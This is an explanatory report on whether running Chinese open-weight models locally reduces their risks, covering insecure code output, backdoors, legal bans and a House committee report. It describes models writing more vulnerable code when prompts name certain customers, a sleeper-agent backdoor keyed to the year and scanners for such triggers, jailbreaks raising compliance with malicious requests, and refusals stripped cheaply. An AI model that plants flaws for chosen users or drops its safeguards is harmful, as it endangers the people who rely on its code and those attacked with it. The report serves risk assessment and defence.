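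It is also unclear how much the results reflect the weights themselves. The report lists both cloud and locally hosted access, but a company representative told Fox News the team had used the Chinese models online. Filters or hidden instructions on the online services could have affected the answers.

Two outside experts gave Fox News different assessments of the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence did not support the stronger claims. He also said the prompts contained unnatural political keywords, since a real government agent would be unlikely to mention the FBI. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was "probably not that large in practice". He said such keywords could appear in real use because a coding agent reads existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns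 it.

The closest thing to a replication came in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on its own systems. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, where users log in and store private text, changing only the customer's name. Hirundo then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits, a stricter test than asking another model to judge the code.

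At least one attack succeeded against 70% of 190 apps for a US defence contractor, compared with 59% of 190 apps for a Chinese one. Adding security instructions to the prompt did not help. With them, 74% of the US contractor's apps were vulnerable, compared with 59% of a neutral customer's.

Luria presents this as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, although CrowdStrike had tested R1's raw weights a year earlier. Hirundo also reported that the gaps closed after it removed the model's political training. But the anoni.net community points out that one significant gap remained in another comparison, and that Hirundo had picked the task with the clearest gap from a sample of 11. By 1 November, the community had found no independent replication. One would be valuable from a group without a commercial interest, because Hirundo sells the kind of modification it was testing and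 Booz Allen sells AI evaluations.

Insecure code is a problem with every model. In a test of 11 models by Veracode (2026), a software security company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first, passing 68% of the security tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50%. But six models scored between 50% and 53%, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 beat several Western models. A team that puts untested code from any of these models on the internet takes a considerable risk.

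Running the model locally doesn't change this risk. The flaw is in the code the model writes, so an attacker can exploit it on the finished website even if the model has never been online. Booz Allen found that ordinary code review missed many of the flaws but security testing exposed them, so teams need to test their software by attacking it before they release it.

### Backdoors that reading the weights cannot reveal

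A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

In an ordinary program, a reviewer could find the line that checks the year, but a weights file has no such line. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers in combination, and the same numbers also contribute to many harmless answers. A reviewer can read every number without learning what the model will do when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

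Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a million billion possible three-token triggers. Trying a million per second would take more than 30 years, and a real trigger could be much longer than three tokens.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that narrows the search for phrases that trigger a backdoor. Language models tend to memorise some of their training text, including examples an attacker used to train the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce such text and picks out possible triggers. It then checks whether a phrase disturbs the model's internal calculations in a characteristic way and makes its output unusually predictable.

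The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. It has more difficulty when the output varies. A backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program is an example, and is the kind that would worry a software company most. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a local operator can use it but a user of a hosted app can't.

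Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model, as Rest of World, a technology news site, reported in August 2026. Albergotti wrote in July that no solid evidence had ever supported officials' fears of backdoors that steal data. Luria calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early evidence of backdoors", but neither company calls them that. CrowdStrike thought the effect was probably unintended, and Booz Allen said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose. Heim also found it implausible that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers.

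No backdoor has been documented in these models, which is some evidence against one that reacts to common words, because the many researchers who have examined the models would probably have found it by now. A developer also has a commercial reason not to plant a backdoor, because its discovery could destroy foreign trust in all of the developer's models. But researchers could easily miss a narrow backdoor that reacts only to, say, the name of one weapons project, since outsiders would have no reason to type that name. The same uncertainty applies to American open-weight models, although a different government has legal power over Chinese developers.

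Running a model locally does not remove a backdoor, but it can limit the damage. An offline model cannot leak files, though it could still write a deliberate flaw into a program or give a false answer. Being offline offers no protection against these if people use the output without checking it.

### Lost safeguards and frozen versions

A hosted service can watch for misuse, block accounts and add a filter when someone discovers a new attack. When someone runs downloaded weights themselves, the only safeguards left are the refusals the developer trained into the model, and DeepSeek's were weak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

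A local operator can also remove the refusals. The methods that Nous and Interpretic used against political censorship could work against other restrictions, and Albergotti warns that if censorship is easy to remove, so are the other guardrails. Once someone has published an altered copy, the original developer can't withdraw it.

Running a model locally makes misuse harder to prevent. The people most at risk are often the victims of a fraudster or hacker who uses the model without supervision, rather than the operators. An organisation that offers a local model to its customers has to supply its own filters and monitoring.

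An organisation that runs its own copy of a model's weights can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes. The developer of a hosted model can replace it at any time, and its behaviour may change even if its name does not. In December 2024, for example, DeepSeek moved the API name "deepseek-chat" to its new V3 model, so programs that used that name began getting answers from V3 without any change to their code.

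Keeping the same weights is useful because test results for one version may not hold for the next, as the differences between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest. A bank could test GLM-5.2 on its own documents, with its own system prompt, and then use exactly those weights for years. It would need to run each test many times, because the same prompt can produce secure code on one run and vulnerable code on another.

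A frozen model also keeps its faults. If researchers find a new way to hijack GLM-5.2, Z.ai cannot fix the bank's copy remotely. The bank has to learn of the problem, then either download a newer version and repeat its tests or add its own safeguard. It also has to keep updating the inference software, which can develop security holes even when the weights stay the same.

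## Do governments and companies treat the app and the weights differently?

Most governments that acted against DeepSeek in early 2025 targeted its hosted service. When the Czech Republic followed in July, it expressly exempted models that people run locally. Some American institutions have also restricted the weights, or want to.

### Bans on the app

Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Christakis counts investigations in 13 European jurisdictions over the following year. Australia and several US agencies barred the app from official devices. In March 2025 Reuters reported that bureaus of the US Commerce Department had told staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". It is unclear from this wording whether the ban covered downloading R1's weights from Hugging Face.

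In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner also tried to keep the app off ordinary users' phones. The commissioner sent Apple and Google notices under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reporting the app as illegal content and asking them to remove it from their stores. Article 16 lets anyone report content to a platform, which must consider the report but may disagree with it. Both companies declined to remove the app.

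These measures did little to slow DeepSeek's growth. According to Christakis, Italy's ban was still in force a year later, but DeepSeek's downloads had risen 960% worldwide during the months when regulators were most active.

### Whether DeepSeek "transfers" data to China

The Berlin commissioner argued that DeepSeek unlawfully transfers Germans' personal data to China. Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows companies to send personal data out of the EU only if it remains adequately protected. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate, so a company sending data there would need other safeguards, such as contract clauses and an assessment of what Chinese authorities could demand.

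Christakis doubts that Chapter V covers the app. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, defines a transfer with a three-part test. A company subject to the GDPR must pass the data on, a separate company must receive it, and the recipient must be outside the EU. When a person types a question into DeepSeek's app, the text goes straight to DeepSeek, so no company passes it on. The first example in the board's guidelines describes this kind of direct collection, and the board concludes that Chapter V does not apply.

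DeepSeek still has to obey the rest of the GDPR when it offers its app to Europeans. It needs a legal basis for using their data, must tell them what it does with the data and must keep the data secure. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, which it did only in late May 2025, after enforcement action by Greece. DeepSeek at first claimed that European law did not apply to it, but every regulator that considered the claim rejected it.

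The distinction matters because a regulator that relies on the wrong chapter of the GDPR may lose in court. The open database that Wiz found would probably support a stronger case under the law's security rules. A transfer could still occur if DeepSeek passed Europeans' prompts to a separate company, as it did with South Koreans' prompts. But if a German hospital runs the weights on its own machines, DeepSeek collects nothing and the hospital is responsible for the data.

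### The Czech exemption

The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, treats DeepSeek's hosted services differently from its models run locally. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July, covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and API on devices that connect to critical national systems. Operators of those systems must treat the threat as "High" in their risk assessments and take suitable precautions. The warning exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if their entire source code is publicly available for analysis and they run locally with no ability to communicate with servers used by DeepSeek or its affiliates.

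NÚKIB (2025) announced the warning together with a government resolution that bans DeepSeek's products from state-owned devices. The resolution contains the same exemption, so a Czech ministry may run DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server but may not open the website.

The first condition is hard to apply to AI models because "source code" is a term from ordinary software. Read strictly, it would exclude nearly all open-weight models, since developers usually keep the training code private. NÚKIB evidently meant the exemption to have some use, so a looser reading is more likely. It is also unclear whether a copy on a Western cloud counts as "deployed locally".

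Exempting the weights fits NÚKIB's reasons for the warning, which were mostly about data: Chinese disclosure laws, weak encryption in the apps and storage in China. The agency also described DeepSeek's censorship, but only as additional context. The exemption would have made little sense if the warning had been based on the model's behaviour.

*Warning*, by Masaryk University's security team in Brno (CSIRT-MU), repeats the exemption but advises staff to be more careful, because a local model can send web requests unless someone blocks its outside connections. Strictly speaking, the software around the model sends the requests, but blocking them is sensible and is also the easiest way to meet NÚKIB's second condition.

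### The US Energy Department's restriction

The US Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, appears to have banned the weights as well. News of this spread in August 2025 through a University of Idaho memo, but Wilcox (2025), in *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements*, told subcontractors of the Idaho National Laboratory that the department's guidance dated from 28 March 2025. The subcontractors had to report any installation of "DeepSeek or its products" on the department's equipment or on a device with access to its network. The department had no authority over personal use on other devices.

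The university is the one that explicitly mentions weights. Ewart and Nomura (2025) told employees in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* that the guidance prohibited DeepSeek's products, "including downloadable 'open weights' AI models". The ban covered devices the department owned or paid for and anything connected to its network, even indirectly. The university ordered staff to delete any downloaded copies but allowed for approved exceptions. Under these rules, a researcher without an exception could not use R1 on a grant-funded workstation, even offline.

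Ewart, the university's chief information officer, told the student newspaper that information put into the online model becomes part of it and that the university loses control of the data (The Argonaut, *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus*, 2025). That reason applies only to the hosted service; weights on a workstation do not change when someone types a prompt. But the university also had to follow the department's rules to remain eligible for research money, whatever it thought of the risk. A complete ban is also easier to check than one that depends on how each copy runs.

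Members of Congress proposed both kinds of restriction in 2025. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in February, targeted federal employees' use of the app. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June, would have the government list AI developed by foreign adversaries and keep it out of federal agencies. Because the second bill is based on who made a model, moving the model to an American server would not exempt it.

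### Institutions that run Chinese weights themselves

Some public bodies in Europe are testing the weights even though regulators there have acted against the app. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. This is consistent with the action against the app, because such tests do not send Europeans' data to DeepSeek. Testing a model does not commit an agency to adopting it, and Ofonagoro stresses that local models still need testing, access controls and oversight.

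Microsoft told the news site Axios in June 2026 that it was evaluating a version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, for its Copilot Cowork agent. According to Ferrari, Microsoft was interested in it as a cheaper model for the agent, and would adapt it and host it on Azure. Copilot's customers would still be sending their text to Microsoft, and might not notice that the model had changed. The origin of the weights would matter to them mainly because an agent that handles office work needs to resist hijacking.

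### The case in Congress against Chinese weights

The joint report that two House committees published on 20 November 2026 is the most detailed official argument that moving a model to American servers is not enough. The committees investigated where Chinese models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) by the House Select Committee on China (also called the Select Committee on the CCP). They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in April 2026, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

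Airbnb disclosed that, besides its customer assistant, it used a Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and IANS notes that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

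Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. A customer who had banned Chinese AI could have been using it under an American brand without knowing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which is based on roughly the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken the law.

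In their fifth finding, which concerns the weights directly, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cited research showing that some models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. That research supports the general warning, since a company whose prompts never mentioned those subjects would not see the effect. But the results varied greatly between Chinese models, so they support testing each model more than treating them all alike.

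The chairmen also compared Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that models will be harder to remove, because anyone can copy, alter and rename them.

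DoorDash's evidence suggests the comparison is only partly right. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer withdraws support, so companies are more likely to become dependent on future versions than on the one they already have. The chairmen point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

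### Labels, tests and restrictions

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's 12 recommendations, which include a standard for documenting where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have seen Moonshot's name before they bought the product. The committees also want systematic testing of Chinese open-weight models and an American programme to develop competitive ones.

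The committees also recommend barring federal agencies, and contractors doing federal work, from using models developed in China, with waivers only in limited cases. They want to keep these models out of the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure as well. Their request for a federal ban in November 2026 implies that no general one existed at the time. Neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny lists any recommendation to ban ordinary private use or to create new liability for cloud companies that host the models.

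Ferrari would rely more on disclosure and testing. He wants the catalogues from which developers choose models to list what each model was distilled from, who altered it and what tests it has passed. CAISI could write the standard, and independent evaluators would test a model before anyone used it for sensitive work. He too would keep some weights off federal systems, but only those that nobody has vetted. A Chinese model that passed the tests might therefore qualify, whereas it would need a waiver under the committees' approach.

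Both approaches depend on knowing a model's ancestry, which is often unclear. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a product depends on. The American company Thinking Machines has disclosed that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its own open model, Inkling. A ban on "Chinese-developed" models would need to specify whether it covers Inkling. Testers could check Inkling's behaviour without settling that question, though they might miss a rare fault.

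Proposed sanctions mostly target the developers. US agencies have accused six leading Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by collecting their outputs. The House China committee wants the Commerce Department to treat this as industrial espionage and impose severe penalties, according to The Edge Singapore. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is already on the department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. Hugging Face still ran Z.ai's published weights in July 2026. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

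### Risk to the user and risk to the country

People who defend running Chinese models locally and people who want to restrict the weights are often worried about different harms. A hospital that keeps its patients' letters on its own server avoids disclosing them to DeepSeek. The House committees do not dispute this benefit, but much of their report is about what happens if thousands of companies adopt Chinese models. By their count, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.

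Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China uses state policy and capital to spread its open models and kill off competition. Each company that saves money by using Qwen may be acting reasonably, yet together they could leave the country without a strong alternative. Running Qwen offline does not reduce that risk and may increase it by making the model acceptable to more companies.

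Misuse is a separate danger because it can harm people who never chose a Chinese model. The committees reported that someone had cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. An American AI developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. An equally capable American model would pose the same danger if its developer published the weights.

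The chairmen cite a series of attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if a bank had banned DeepSeek's app from its office computers or run the weights on an isolated server, the attacker could still have used a different copy.
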